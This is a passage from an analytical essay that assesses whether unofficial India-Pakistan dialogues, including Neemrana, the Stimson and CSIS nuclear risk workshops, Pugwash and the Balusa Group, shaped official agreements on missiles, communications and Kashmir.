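The former American diplomat gave a very different account, in which participants had openly expressed views "quite widely askew from official opinion". Both descriptions could be accurate. Yasmeen and Dixit were writing about core issues, and members may well have spoken freely about trade or visas but kept to the official line on Kashmir or nuclear weapons. If so, the frankness did not extend to the subjects on which an arms control agreement would depend.

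Shah also found that the membership had closed. The same people attended year after year, and some had been to almost every workshop in the region. They repeated themselves "with slight changes of words and tone". Some members recognised the problem, but the group never set up a formal way to replace anyone. Leaving hurt a member's prestige, and the organisers needed retired officials, who had the influence to arrange such sensitive meetings. One member defended the arrangement, saying newcomers would erode the rapport the teams had built. A South Asian scholar told Shah that Neemrana "cannot achieve what it has not already accomplished". Shah suggested limiting how often one person could attend, or keeping one or two core members and asking them to bring in new people. By 1992, an American foundation officer and a British academic had already started summer schools for young analysts because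 younger people were being excluded.

Shah's more damaging finding was that former officials had little influence. The Americans had assumed that a former foreign secretary or army chief could get a message to the country's leaders and have it taken seriously. But Shah regarded even former army chiefs as outsiders, and wrote that seniority and connections were useful "only for securing personal favors". An ex-official who tried something bold, he thought, would meet stiff opposition from the institution he had served.

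If Shah is right, Neemrana had members who repeated the official line and still had no influence, which is worse than the choice Kaye describes between insiders and independent thinkers.

Shah probably overstates the point. Niaz Naik, a former Pakistani foreign secretary who later led Pakistan's Neemrana team, took part in secret talks on Kashmir with Prime Minister Vajpayee's side in the spring of 1999. The Indian magazine Frontline describes him using a tourist map from a Delhi hotel to explain the course of the river Chenab. Naik was clearly still an insider after he retired, but his authority in those talks came from his prime minister. The case shows that leaders sometimes used the people who went to such meetings, but it is weak evidence of whether they used ideas from the meetings.

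Critics also objected to the secrecy, for the reasons already described. As a compromise, Shah proposed that the group publish the general theme of its discussions first and detailed reports later, and admit some journalists and academics as observers.

The dialogue's defenders, however, pointed out that politics had postponed its meetings but never ended them. The former American diplomat called Neemrana a "bellwether" that had legitimised an idea unknown in either country since independence. Shah counted more than forty unofficial initiatives in the region by 1997, so the claim that Neemrana led the way is at least plausible. Shah also thought it "evident" that both governments had found the channel valuable while they had no serious official dialogue. Shah inferred this from the fact that they let it continue, but they could also have done so because it required nothing of them and pleased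 the Americans.

### What reached the governments

The group regularly reported its progress to both governments, and members wrote articles about the ideas they had discussed. Members also met ministers and serving officials at private gatherings, where they could pass on their impressions of the other side. Shah thought these private conversations were useful because the governments otherwise depended on intelligence reports, which tended to be biased and alarmist. The conversations are also the hardest of the three channels to check, because they leave no record.

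In about 1997 the members went beyond reporting and submitted a joint policy paper on Kashmir to both governments. Shah says the paper identified options for resolving the dispute but does not list them, so we can't tell from Shah's account whether it recommended one solution or only set out several, which would have been much easier for two loyal teams to sign. A joint text on Kashmir was still an achievement for people who had spent years disagreeing about whether to discuss Kashmir first. Shah could not establish whether either government had considered the group's proposals.

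Kaye was harsher, judging that the process had lost momentum by the mid-1990s and had no measurable effect on policy. A dialogue that works by changing what a few people think might have effects that nobody could measure. But Neemrana's sponsors had promised prompt influence on governments during a crisis, and that should have left some trace, at least in the memoirs of the people influenced.

The best candidate for an effect on policy dates from 2004, long after the dialogue had supposedly lost momentum. The two governments were trying to start a bus service across the Line of Control, between Srinagar on the Indian side and Muzaffarabad on the Pakistani side, but could not agree on what documents passengers should carry. India had asked for passports, and Pakistan feared that passports would make the military line look like an international border. Dawn reported that October that a Neemrana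 round in New Delhi had agreed to propose that Kashmiris cross with a simple travel document and no passport or visa. Naik led the Pakistani team and Maharajakrishna Rasgotra, another former foreign secretary, led the Indian one.

In February 2005 the foreign ministers announced that the bus would run and that passengers would travel on entry permits instead of passports. The first buses left that April. The official solution closely resembled the Neemrana proposal of four months earlier, so the idea may have passed from the dialogue into official policy.

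It is not proven, because officials were working on the same problem at the same time, and a special permit is a fairly obvious answer when one side insists on passports and the other refuses them. Dawn treated the proposal as a sign that the governments might be close to agreement, which suggests that the idea could have passed from officials to their retired colleagues. A government can test the reaction to a concession by letting former foreign secretaries propose it first. That would still have been useful, and close to what Montville had in mind, but the dialogue would have been testing an official idea rather than supplying a new one. To settle the matter, someone who negotiated for either government would have to say where the idea for the permit came from.

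### Lapse and revival

By 2018 Neemrana had not met for about three years, and official relations had collapsed over the same period. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2020) lists the invitations and proposals that Narendra Modi's government had made to Pakistan since 2014, and says that attacks on the air base at Pathankot and an army camp at Uri followed in 2016. Visas had become almost impossible to get, so most Track II meetings took place in other countries.

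Pakistan had its own reason for delay. Official sources told Firstpost that it had been Pakistan's turn to host but that Islamabad had refused to approve the meeting, apparently to show its displeasure at India's refusal to hold official talks. So although the dialogue was unofficial, either government could hold up a meeting.

The group finally met in Islamabad from 28 to 30 April 2018. Vivek Katju, a retired diplomat whom Dawn described as close to India's ruling party, led the Indian side. His delegation included Rakesh Sood, another former diplomat, and J.S. Rajput, who had run India's national council for school education. Inam-ul-Haq, a former foreign secretary, led the Pakistani side, which included Ishrat Husain, a former head of the central bank, and, according to The Wire, the former minister Javed Jabbar. Apart from Rajput and Husain, these were much the same sort of people that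 Shah's critics had complained about twenty-one years earlier.

Pakistan's foreign secretary, Tehmina Janjua, gave a dinner for the participants, and The News reported that India's high commissioner, Ajay Bisaria, also hosted them. Neemrana may have been an exception to the dismissive attitude Misri expressed in June 2026, or that attitude may have hardened since 2018.

Pakistan's foreign ministry and the Pakistani delegates kept the meeting quiet, while India's ministry leaked it to selected journalists. A writer in Indian Defence Review expressed surprise that the public heard of the talks only after they had taken place. The organisers issued no statement, and the recommendations they planned to send to both foreign ministries did not become public. A source told The Wire that the two sides had agreed that all issues between the countries should be resolved through talks. This had already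 been Pakistan's official position, and it left India's condition on terrorism unresolved.

Both sides had low expectations. Firstpost's sources said India had allowed the visit so that participants could gauge the mood in Pakistan on security, the economy and Afghanistan. New Delhi reportedly wanted to see the result of Pakistan's July election before deciding about official talks. Pakistan's governing party did not want to give its opponents another chance to call its leaders friends of Modi.

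Kanwal Sibal, a former Indian foreign secretary and a member of the group, stayed away. He did not object to the dialogue itself. He said that it had survived some very difficult times and that both sides had felt it important to keep the tradition alive, but he did not think the meeting "would yield significant results in the current circumstances". As a member, Sibal knew what the group could do. He attributed the problem to the state of relations between the governments, which he evidently didn't think a good meeting could change.

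Sibal was right about the results. The two governments had not revived their official dialogue by August 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). By then the Pulwama bombing and the Indian air strike had made relations worse than when the group met.

There appears to be no public report of a Neemrana meeting since April 2018. Other groups continued to meet. The Express Tribune's *First round of Pak-India Track-II talks begins today* (2019) reported a dialogue in Islamabad that July, organised by the Regional Peace Institute, with Pakistani foreign ministry officials taking part. Neemrana could have met again without it becoming public, since the 2018 round became known through a leak. But the group's main claim to influence was its standing with the two foreign ministries, and it would have trouble keeping that through eight years without a publicly reported meeting.

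### Neemrana and the three explanations

The idea that governments handed their work to retired officials fits the dates poorly. When the Neemrana group first met, the foreign secretaries were already partway through seven rounds of official talks, which continued alongside it for more than two years. Official talks also resumed in 1997 and again in 2004, while the group was active.

More awkwardly, Pakistan held back a Neemrana round before the 2018 meeting in protest at India's refusal of official talks. It would have had no reason to do so unless it thought the round was worth something to India. It may have feared that India would get the benefits of contact, and look reasonable abroad, while still refusing official talks. India did then learn about the mood in Pakistan without changing its policy. This is a mild form of displacement, since India would almost certainly have refused official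 talks anyway, but it suggests that Pakistan took the danger of displacement seriously.

The best evidence for the contact explanation comes from the gap in official talks between January 1994 and March 1997, when the group kept meeting and sent reports to both capitals. But the loss of momentum Kaye describes falls in the same years, when a substitute for official contact should have been busiest. After 2015, the group stopped meeting during a run of attacks and military tension, so it failed to keep people talking through the next comparable interruption. By the time it resumed, according to The News, the two national security advisers and the armies' DGMOs were already in touch. Even for the good years, nobody has pointed to a particular message or misunderstanding that the governments would have missed without Neemrana.

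The political-obstacle explanation fits most of the story. Official disagreement about Kashmir reappeared among the four baskets, official displeasure kept the group from meeting, and the one proposal that resembles later policy came when both governments already wanted a bus. But the members were not independent of the politics they were supposed to get around. Because the organisers picked people who would defend national positions, the deadlock could reflect the choice of members as much as any conflict of interest between the two states. Shah proposed bringing in academics, journalists and younger people, who might have produced better ideas. Shah's evidence about influence makes this remedy look weak, because these people would hardly have had more influence than a former army chief over the few people who made strategic policy.

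Neemrana is also a poor test of whether the governments would have rejected a finished arms control plan, because it does not seem to have given them one. Nuclear weapons were a separate topic in the dialogue, but its known proposals were about Kashmir. There is no public sign that its members ever agreed on a limit to warheads or missiles.

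## American-run workshops and the nuclear risk agreements

The Neemrana group left no known plan for limiting nuclear weapons, but other unofficial meetings dealt with nuclear dangers directly. American institutions ran several of them. These institutions included the Stimson Center and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both research institutes in Washington, and Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American government's nuclear weapons laboratories.

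Michael Krepon, who co-founded Stimson, made the strongest claim for this work in Arms Control Wonk's *Track II* (2018). He wrote that every risk-reduction measure India and Pakistan agreed to after their 1988 pledge not to attack each other's nuclear sites had been "bruited about in Track II meetings", and that Stimson and others had proposed them earlier. If he was right, unofficial dialogue has been much better at getting ideas into official agreements than Neemrana's record alone would suggest.

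Workshop participants probably discussed each of these measures, but Krepon dates only one of the discussions, so readers cannot tell from his account whether the others took place before the governments took up the same ideas. He also names no official who took an idea from a workshop into a negotiation. He was describing his own life's work, though he did not claim that it had achieved a great deal. He called the list of agreements "far-too-limited" and blamed Indian and Pakistani leaders for not feeling compelled to do more.

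*Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye 2007), a RAND study, gives the claim some support. Kaye found the South Asian dialogues somewhat more effective than those in the Middle East, and the study's summary lists notice of missile tests and military exercises among the measures first discussed in Track II. But she judged the dialogues' direct effect on official policy to be limited.

### The measures of 1990 to 1992

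The claim is weakest for the earliest agreements. Newbill (1998), in *English Media Commentary in India and Pakistan on Confidence-Building Measures, 1990–1997*, recounts that India sent Pakistan its package of confidence-building measures on 28 May 1990, soon after the Gates mission. Stimson's project had barely begun by then. Krepon, McCoy and Rudolph (1993), in *A Handbook of Confidence-Building Measures for Regional Security*, described it in September 1993 as the work of the past three years, which puts its start in about 1990. The American government's WORLDNET discussions also began that year. A workshop would have had a few months at most to suggest exercise notices or airspace rules to Indian officials.

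The officials hardly needed a workshop to think of giving notice of military exercises. In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an exercise called Brasstacks, the largest in South Asia since 1947, near the Pakistani border. Pakistan's generals could not tell what India intended, and the two countries came close to war. Pakistan held a large exercise in 1989. Advance notice is a fairly obvious way to prevent such scares. In June 1990 a writer in The Nation, a Pakistani newspaper, complained that most of India's points looked like a rehash of what the two governments had been discussing for nine years. If the complaint was accurate, the list was older than any of the unofficial dialogues.

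Serving officials also did the detailed work. In December 1990 they agreed that the two directors general of military operations would talk every week on their hotline. In the days before the foreign secretaries met in April 1991, Pakistani and Indian military officials met to settle the terms of the agreements on exercises and airspace. Newbill credits American urging for the turn to confidence-building measures, and Americans may well have supplied some of the ideas. But Gates was the president's envoy, so his urging was official pressure.

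There is even less evidence linking the workshops to the chemical weapons declaration of 1992, which Krepon's post does not mention separately. A speaker in the Parliament of India later recalled that Prime Minister P.V. Narasimha Rao's government had sent Pakistan a comprehensive set of confidence-building proposals in the early 1990s. The speaker did not say where the proposals came from, but the recollection suggests that Indian officials were drawing up their own.

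Krepon's claim can therefore be true of these years only in a loose sense. People outside government were discussing such measures at about the same time as people inside it, and both groups could draw on what NATO and the Soviet bloc had done in Europe.

### How missile-test notification became policy

Advance notice of missile tests supports Krepon's argument better, because the governments took it up only in 1998, after years of workshops. But by then the idea had a public model in the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to warn each other of ballistic missile launches. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) treats that agreement as the foundation for later ones, including India and Pakistan's.

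The earliest documented step between India and Pakistan came at the foreign secretaries' talks in Islamabad from 16 to 18 October 1998. Disarmament Diplomacy's *India and Pakistan Discuss CBMs* (1998) reports that, two days after the talks ended, an Indian official told journalists that India had proposed the early exchange of information about missile tests and procedures to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. India also wanted communications links that were "fail-safe, secure and dedicated". Four months later, the Lahore memorandum promised "fail-safe and secure communications". The similar wording is among the better clues to the origin of that promise, and it suggests that the promise came from India's proposal in official talks.

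The officials could have got the idea of missile notices from a workshop, or from a retired colleague who had attended one. They could equally have read the 1988 agreement, or heard about it from American diplomats, who were then holding high-level talks with both countries on non-proliferation. Those talks also gave the two governments a reason to look responsible. On 21 October the US Congress allowed President Clinton to waive the sanctions imposed after the nuclear tests, and a State Department official said any waiver would depend on substantial progress in the talks.

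Sandia National Laboratories was also working on the subject. Its paper *Missile Control in South Asia and the Role of Cooperative Monitoring Technology* has an appendix on missile agreements between other countries. But the paper is dated October 1998, the month of the Islamabad talks, so the published version came too late to prompt India's proposal.

After Lahore the idea no longer needed an unofficial sponsor, because both foreign secretaries had signed a promise to conclude an agreement. Fighting and a long military standoff then held it up for five years. When official talks resumed in 2004, it moved quickly by the standards of the two governments:

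- On 19 and 20 June 2004 official experts agreed to conclude an agreement with technical parameters. The foreign secretaries approved this a week later, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2004), the upper house of India's parliament.
- By the end of that summer's diplomacy, as Kohlmeier (2004), in *India, Pakistan Seek Missile Test Pact*, judged, the planned warning system was its most concrete result.
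- In December the experts reached an understanding that each side would give notice in a structured format, according to The Tribune's *India, Pak okay pact on ballistic missiles* (2004).
- In August 2005 the two sides nearly finished the text, but the Arms Control Association reports that bargaining over the final wording delayed the signing until October.

Every documented step from October 1998 onwards is official. Track II may have mattered before then, when nobody was recording who had heard what, but it does not seem to explain the timing. Seven years passed between India's proposal and the signing. The change came in 2003 and 2004, when the armies stopped firing across the Line of Control and the leaders agreed to talk again.

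### Nuclear accidents and incidents at sea

The one discussion that Krepon dates weakens his claim. He recalled, adding "if I'm not mistaken", that Indians and Pakistanis first discussed the consequences of a nuclear accident or a limited nuclear strike together at Stimson workshops in 2002 and 2003. He considered these subjects "beyond the pale" for official talks. But India had officially raised accidental launches in October 1998, and at Lahore, three years before the workshops, both governments had promised to tell each other immediately about any nuclear accident. That promise led to the 2007 agreement.

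Krepon may have had in mind something broader than a promise to notify the other side of an accident, such as working out together what an accident would do to people on both sides of the border. Officials may never have attempted that. Krepon thought the most useful workshops took up subjects on which governments had not yet written talking points, and this was one. If the discussions taught retired generals something that their serving successors could not discuss with the other side, that supports the contact explanation, but it does not show that the 2007 agreement came from Track II.

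The workshops could have supplied detail that the agreement needed. According to The Diplomat, the agreement does not make clear how the governments would communicate or what information they would share. Mishra and Ahmed, two visiting scholars at Sandia, later studied the agreement together in *Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, but the governments had already reaffirmed it in 2012.

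On naval incidents too, specialists outside government worked out the details of an official promise, and the governments did less than they had promised. After India and Pakistan promised at Lahore to conclude an agreement on such incidents, a Stimson report proposed maritime risk reduction centres, where the two sides would exchange information about boundary violations and firing tests. The governments settled for the coast guard link of 2005.

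### The CSIS project of 2003–04

One case allows a closer test of the workshops' influence, because the participants published exactly what they wanted just before officials met on the same subject. Between December 2003 and May 2004, CSIS brought together six Indians, six Pakistanis and five Americans for three meetings in the English towns of Woodstock and Cobham. CSIS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia* (2004) gives their names and conclusions.

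The participants included a former foreign secretary from each country, a former Pakistani army chief, a former Indian director general of military operations, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission and a former head of India's domestic intelligence service. Group Captain Khalid Banuri, a serving officer in the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, attended as a government observer. This made the project closer to Track 1.5 on the Pakistani side. The participant list includes no serving Indian official.

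The group recommended that each country open a nuclear risk reduction centre, staffed around the clock and connected to the other by a secure line. According to a Stimson Center paper, the idea came from a working group organised by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, and in 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up such centres. Nunn later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the foundation that supported the CSIS project.

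The Indian and Pakistani centres would have had more to do than the American and Soviet ones. They would have sent the notices that existing agreements required, such as those about large exercises. They would also have warned of events the other side might misread, including cruise missile tests, hijackings and large explosions. If one country noticed something alarming across the border, its centre could have asked the other centre for an explanation. The staffs would have met regularly, kept records of how well both sides observed their agreements, and held joint drills.

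One of the group's examples for a drill was a missile test that veered off course. Such a drill might have helped in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. But a centre would not have guaranteed a prompt message from India, because the group left each government free to decide what to report.

Cost was no obstacle, as the group estimated that a dedicated cable for text and voice would cost each government $10,000 to $50,000 a year, and a satellite channel with video about $560,000. The group acknowledged that either side might use its centre to spread false information or collect intelligence, and that another channel could add to the confusion in a crisis. It thought these risks were manageable and advised the governments not to wait for progress on Kashmir.

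The last workshop ended on 15 May 2004, and the official experts met five weeks later. They agreed to upgrade the hotline between the directors general of military operations, set up a secure hotline between the foreign secretaries, and conclude the missile-test agreement, according to Dawn's *CBM talks focus on notification of tests*. They did not agree to the nuclear risk reduction centres. The Indian news site siliconindia had run the headline *N-risk reduction centers in India, Pak likely* when Stimson published its own paper on the idea, but in 2022 The Diplomat still described the centres as unrealised.

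Both lists include better communications and missile notices, but this overlap does not show that the CSIS group succeeded, because the governments had already promised at Lahore to review and improve their communications links and to conclude a missile-test agreement. The group mentioned missile notices as an example of a future agreement that its centres could serve. The centres were the group's own addition, and the governments did not take them up. At most, the group may have influenced procedure. It advised using message formats agreed beforehand, and that December the experts settled on a "structured format" for missile notices. Even this is weak evidence, because the Americans and Soviets had also used set formats.

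M.K. Narayanan, the former intelligence chief in the group, became India's national security adviser in January 2005 and held the post when the governments signed the agreements of 2005 and 2007. Few unofficial dialogues have a member in so high a post, so it is difficult to blame the project's failure on poor contacts. However, he may have had doubts about the centres that a joint report would not show.

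The case also doesn't fit a simple version of the political-obstacle explanation, in which governments accept any measure that barely constrains their armed forces. The centres were cheap and would have limited no weapons, yet the governments did not accept them. Perhaps the armies preferred a hotline they controlled to a new office that could question them, or the two foreign ministries thought two hotlines were enough. Either would be a fairly ordinary bureaucratic reason, not a conflict over deterrence.

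### What tracing an idea can prove

Even if Krepon's claim is true, it is less informative than it sounds. Specialists at unofficial meetings had been going through the possible measures since about 1990. Krepon wrote that one Stimson initiative alone had produced dozens of proposals, and that plenty of old ones had still not been taken up. If participants discuss nearly every possible measure, whatever the governments eventually sign will have come up at some workshop. It would be more useful to know what share of the workshops' proposals the governments adopted, and whether those proposals did better than ideas that nobody had discussed unofficially, but nobody seems to have counted.

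The Delhi–Lahore bus illustrates the difficulty. ThePrint reports that people had suggested the service several times in Track II dialogues, but also that the idea came up on the spot in September 1998, when Nawaz Sharif told Atal Bihari Vajpayee about driving his own car to Delhi for the 1982 Asian Games. Both accounts can be true. Someone in the room may have remembered a Track II proposal, or Sharif's story may have made people think of a bus, and even a participant might not be able to say which.

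Workshops also get ideas from governments. Rafi uz Zaman Khan, an officer in Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, wrote the Stimson paper on risk reduction centres. A proposal that a serving official tries out at an American institute is not necessarily an unofficial idea.

Counting workshops can also mislead, because the same people went to many of them. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, was the principal author of a Sandia paper on missiles that grew out of a Stimson workshop at Woodstock in May 2003. He thanked Jehangir Karamat, the former army chief, and V.R. Raghavan, the former Indian director general of military operations, for their help. All three men and a manager from Sandia were in the CSIS group that began meeting in Woodstock that December. If Stimson, Sandia and CSIS all backed a measure, the support might have come from much the same group of people each time.

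Better evidence would be a detail too unusual for two groups to have invented separately. The missile-test agreement has several candidates, such as the length of its test period and its distance rules. An earlier workshop paper with the same figures would strongly suggest that they came from the workshops. Testimony from a negotiator would also help, particularly one with no stake in the workshops. Kaye comes closest, describing Indian policymakers who had attended Track II workshops and turned foreign participants' ideas into their own initiative calling for an organisation to monitor confidence-building measures. The idea reached policymakers but apparently went no further, since Cervasio and colleagues were still recommending a monitoring body in 2024.

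Some kinds of influence would leave no such trace. According to the RAND study, few people in the region knew the basic concepts of arms control before the 1990s, and the dialogues helped to create a large community that did. Officials who can consult these people may draft an agreement faster and make fewer mistakes. This benefit is plausible, but it can't be credited to any particular workshop, and it would appear only after leaders had decided they wanted an agreement.

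### Proposals that would have limited missiles

The workshops went beyond hotlines and warnings. After the 1998 tests, Sidhu, Cloughley and colleagues urged India, Pakistan and China, in a collection of essays for Stimson, to consider leaving their ballistic missiles undeployed. Pakistan's strategic restraint regime included a similar idea, but the proposal was not adopted, despite support from outside specialists and one of the two governments. One of the essayists, the former American ambassador Teresita Schaffer, was later a member of the CSIS group, which did not recommend any limits on weapons.

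If India and Pakistan limited their missiles, each would need a way to check on the other. Manoj Joshi had raised this problem in the Indian newspaper The Hindu in June 1990. The Americans and Soviets watched each other with satellites and other elaborate equipment, and Joshi asked what India and Pakistan would use. He suggested that they inspect each other at short notice and fly aircraft with cameras over each other's territory.

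Visiting Indian and Pakistani scholars at Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center in Albuquerque studied which monitoring technologies the two countries could use to verify an agreement, and the 1998 missile paper lists them. The governments have not built such monitoring into any of their nuclear or missile agreements, and the CSIS group put it off to "some later stage". Sandia's work weakens the argument that arms control failed because nobody knew how to verify it. But a list of sensors falls well short of a scheme that two armies could accept, and some South Asians were bound to distrust monitoring advice from an American weapons laboratory.

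The Shanghai Process offers the sharpest contrast with missile-test notification. This dialogue, under way by the mid-1990s, included Chinese and American specialists as well as Indians and Pakistanis. Its participants proposed a missile freeze, but no government adopted it. Chinese participation made the group better placed than any purely Indian–Pakistani one to address India's objection about China, although the Chinese specialists could not commit Beijing to anything. In April 1999, less than two months after promising at Lahore to warn each other of missile tests, India tested its Agni II and Pakistan its Ghauri II.

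Specialists had discussed both a freeze and a warning system at unofficial meetings in the same decade. The warning system, which let both countries go on testing, became policy, while the freeze would have stopped programmes that both armed forces wanted. This roughly fits the political-obstacle explanation, but the two proposals also differed in other ways. A freeze that satisfied India would have needed China's agreement as well, making it harder to negotiate regardless of what the armies wanted. The freeze also lacked public support. Shah reports that critics faulted both the Shanghai meetings and Neemrana for their secrecy, and a proposal that requires an army to give something up needs politicians and voters who have at least heard of it.

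### The summer schools

Some organisers hoped for slower influence, through people who had not yet entered government. In September 1992 George Perkovich, of the American foundation W. Alton Jones, and Chris Smith, of King's College London, travelled to the region to start a programme for young scientists, scholars and journalists. They took the idea from the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had brought young American and Soviet scientists together in the 1980s. Krepon helped convene some of the early gatherings of young analysts at Neemrana Fort and at Murree, a Pakistani hill town. Some of the Indians had never visited Pakistan before.

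The summer school programme had met four times by August 1997, twice in each country. It and a similar winter workshop in Sri Lanka had reached about 150 young Indians and Pakistanis. The organisers wanted to teach them the technical side of arms control and expected a generation with no memory of partition to find it easier to deal with the other country. Shah shared this hope but also mentioned a Canadian analyst, John Thompson, who argued that the grandchildren of people who suffered a trauma may be more eager for revenge, partly out of guilt at having missed the trauma.

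Shah thought the schools created friendships and helped careers but did less to build expertise. Perkovich blamed this on the lack of institutions in South Asia that would support independent work on security. Graduates who wanted to keep studying nuclear policy had few places to do so outside the government and institutes close to it.

An American foundation officer complained to Shah about the schools' silence on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. India refused to sign it in 1996, a decision widely approved at home, and Pakistan did not sign either. The officer asked where the "new blood" of the summer school had been during the debate, and said "not one single voice" among its graduates had challenged the prevailing view in either country.

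This was one anonymous funder's impression, and Shah did not check it against what the graduates had published. The graduates' silence is also a poor measure of what they thought, since some may have studied the treaty carefully and agreed with their governments. That would be a respectable outcome for a school, though not the one its sponsors wanted. Other critics had the opposite worry, that a mostly American faculty was pushing an anti-nuclear line. Shah found some truth in this, and the organisers had already replaced nuclear arms control on the syllabus with broader topics such as "cooperative security". They were also recruiting more South Asian teachers, with a balance of hawks and doves.

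The complaint still raises a real difficulty. The treaty was the most important arms control question either country faced in those years, and outsiders had trained these young people specifically to discuss it. Either they disagreed with their governments and kept quiet, in which case the schools had changed some minds without making dissent safer, or they agreed, and several years of workshops had not changed the consensus. But the founders had always expected to wait until their students reached positions of power, so Shah was writing too early to judge the result. A student who was 25 at the first school in 1993 is now 58, old enough to have become an ambassador or a general.

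## Kashmir proposals and the official back channels

For about three years in the mid-2000s, the leaders of India and Pakistan both wanted a settlement on Kashmir and negotiated in secret. Unofficial groups had been circulating plans for Kashmir since at least 1998. Those plans and the leaders' terms are both fairly well known, which makes Kashmir a better test of unofficial influence than missile notices. The leaders negotiated through personal envoys, so any influence the groups had must have come through ideas or people.

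### The Kashmir Study Group

Farooq Kathwari, a Kashmir-born businessman who ran the American furniture chain Ethan Allen, helped form the Kashmir Study Group in 1996. According to Business Standard, its 25 members were prominent Americans, including a senator, two members of the House of Representatives and six former ambassadors. The group consulted Indians, Pakistanis and Kashmiris and then wrote its own plan, so it was not really a dialogue between the two countries.

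Some of its members drafted that plan in 1998. Under the plan, as described in *Kashmir* (Kathwari, 2002), part of the former princely state of Jammu and Kashmir would become "a sovereign entity without international personality". It would have its own government and make its own laws, except on defence and foreign affairs. No troops would be stationed there, and its people would have free access to both India and Pakistan. An internationally supervised process would find out which areas wanted to join. The Line of Control would stay until the two governments agreed to change it. In a February 2000 version, the group offered a choice between one entity straddling the Line and two entities, one on each side.

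The group gave the 1998 plan to officials in both countries, and Kathwari met leaders of India, Pakistan and Kashmir to hear their views. He called the reaction in the region "guarded" but generally positive. A hostile writer in Indian Defence Review says Kathwari brought such proposals to India in March 1999 with the government's full knowledge. Both governments therefore had plenty of time to consider the group's ideas before their envoys began work. But the plan required India to accept a sovereign Kashmir, however limited its sovereignty, and an international role in creating it. India had always refused both.

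### The Pugwash meetings

The Pugwash Conferences, an international organisation that scientists founded in 1957 to reduce nuclear danger, held workshops for Indians and Pakistanis in 2002 and 2003. Kathwari presented the Study Group's plan at one in Geneva. At another Geneva workshop, in May 2003, participants discussed how to restart official talks. *Geneva Workshop on South Asian Security* (Ahmed, 2003) includes a proposal for five working groups, one of them on Kashmir, in which deadlock in one group would not hold up the rest. The Composite Dialogue already worked much this way, so the participants were mostly asking the governments to return to an official idea.

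In December 2004, Pugwash held a workshop in Kathmandu for more than fifty people from India, Pakistan and both sides of the Line of Control. According to Pugwash's *Kathmandu workshop on Jammu and Kashmir and the India-Pakistan Dialogue* (2004), politicians and civic groups from the two sides of the Line had not been able to meet like this for decades. Many participants agreed that the United Nations' plan for a plebiscite was obsolete. Their working groups recommended buses, roads and trade across the Line, border markets, and joint development projects.

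Both governments helped arrange the meeting. Pugwash paid particular tribute to J.N. Dixit, India's national security adviser, who died a few weeks later. As a retired foreign secretary, Dixit had attended a Pugwash workshop in Switzerland in 2003. In *Approach to Solve Kashmir Problem*, the Kashmiri separatist leader Geelani (2004) recalled Dixit arguing there that Kashmir was more than a territorial dispute and needed a new political approach.

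By 2006 Pugwash was taking ideas from Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf. The Daily Star's *Musharraf Says Kashmir should enjoy self-governance* (2006) reported that in January he urged India to respond to his proposal for demilitarisation and self-government. In March about fifty delegates met at a Pugwash conference in Islamabad to discuss his idea of self-governance, according to Rediff's *Pugwash conference on J&K begins* (2006). Dawn's *Musharraf renews demilitarisation, autonomy proposals* (2006) reported that he addressed the delegates and argued that such a solution would make the Line of Control irrelevant. His audience included politicians from Indian-administered Kashmir, among them Omar Abdullah, a member of India's parliament.

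Pugwash also continued after the secret talks had stalled. In March 2008 it held a meeting on economic cooperation within Kashmir, according to its *Colombo Workshop on Intra-Kashmir Economic Cooperation* (2008). The meeting's rapporteur, Moeed Yusuf, became Pakistan's national security adviser in 2021.

### The Balusa Group and the pipeline

The Balusa Group had closer ties to power than either the Study Group or Pugwash. Its organiser, Shirin Tahir-Kheli, had been director for South Asia at the US National Security Council. *Track II Indo-Pakistani Diplomacy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017), the group's own account of its work, dates the group from 1995 to 2003. Tahir-Kheli first asked both prime ministers for support, because she expected members to have trouble getting visas without it. She then chose five Indians, five Pakistanis and one other American, her brother Toufiq Siddiqi,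 a specialist in energy and the environment.

Tahir-Kheli wanted senior officials who were still serving or had just retired. Major General Mahmud Ali Durrani still ran Pakistan's ordnance factories and attended with the army's informal approval, which made the group Track 1.5 on the Pakistani side. The Indians included a recently retired head of the air force. She also recruited politicians from two main parties in each country, so that the talks could continue after a change of government.

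The group looked for projects that would benefit both countries, and Durrani took up a natural gas pipeline. In Himal Southasian's *The issue is fundamentally settled*, Durrani recalled that he learned all he could about pipelines and that a representative of the Indian company Reliance Industries told him this one would work. By 2005, officials from Iran, Pakistan and India were negotiating over a $4 billion pipeline from an Iranian gas field across Pakistan to western India. Mani Shankar Aiyar, a founding member of Balusa, was India's petroleum minister that year. Durrani said the members felt "redeemed".

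They were too optimistic. Stimson Center's *Pipeline Peace* lists the price of the gas and American opposition to any project that would benefit Iran among the obstacles. A former American official had organised the group, but the United States still opposed the pipeline. India left the project in 2008, and according to *Iran-Pakistan Gas Pipeline*, from the Pakistani economics institute PIDE, Pakistan was still debating in 2026 whether it could use the gas. The pipeline would have benefited both countries, and a former Balusa member ran the relevant Indian ministry, but that was not enough to get it built.

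Balusa's members later held high office. Jaswant Singh became India's external affairs minister in 1998. Durrani became Pakistan's national security adviser, Shah Mahmood Qureshi its foreign minister and Shahid Khaqan Abbasi its prime minister. Shahryar Khan, a former foreign secretary, later represented Pakistan in the Kashmir back channel. This mainly shows that Tahir-Kheli was good at picking people who would become influential. Singh was foreign minister during the Kargil war and the standoff of 2001–02, and knowing Balusa's Pakistani members did not prevent either.

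The group also says that India and Pakistan exchanged messages through it during the Kargil war. This would be a clear example of useful contact, but the group does not say who carried the messages, what they contained or whether anyone replied. The prime ministers had another way to communicate, since Niaz Naik had been holding secret talks with Vajpayee's side that spring.

### What the envoys negotiated

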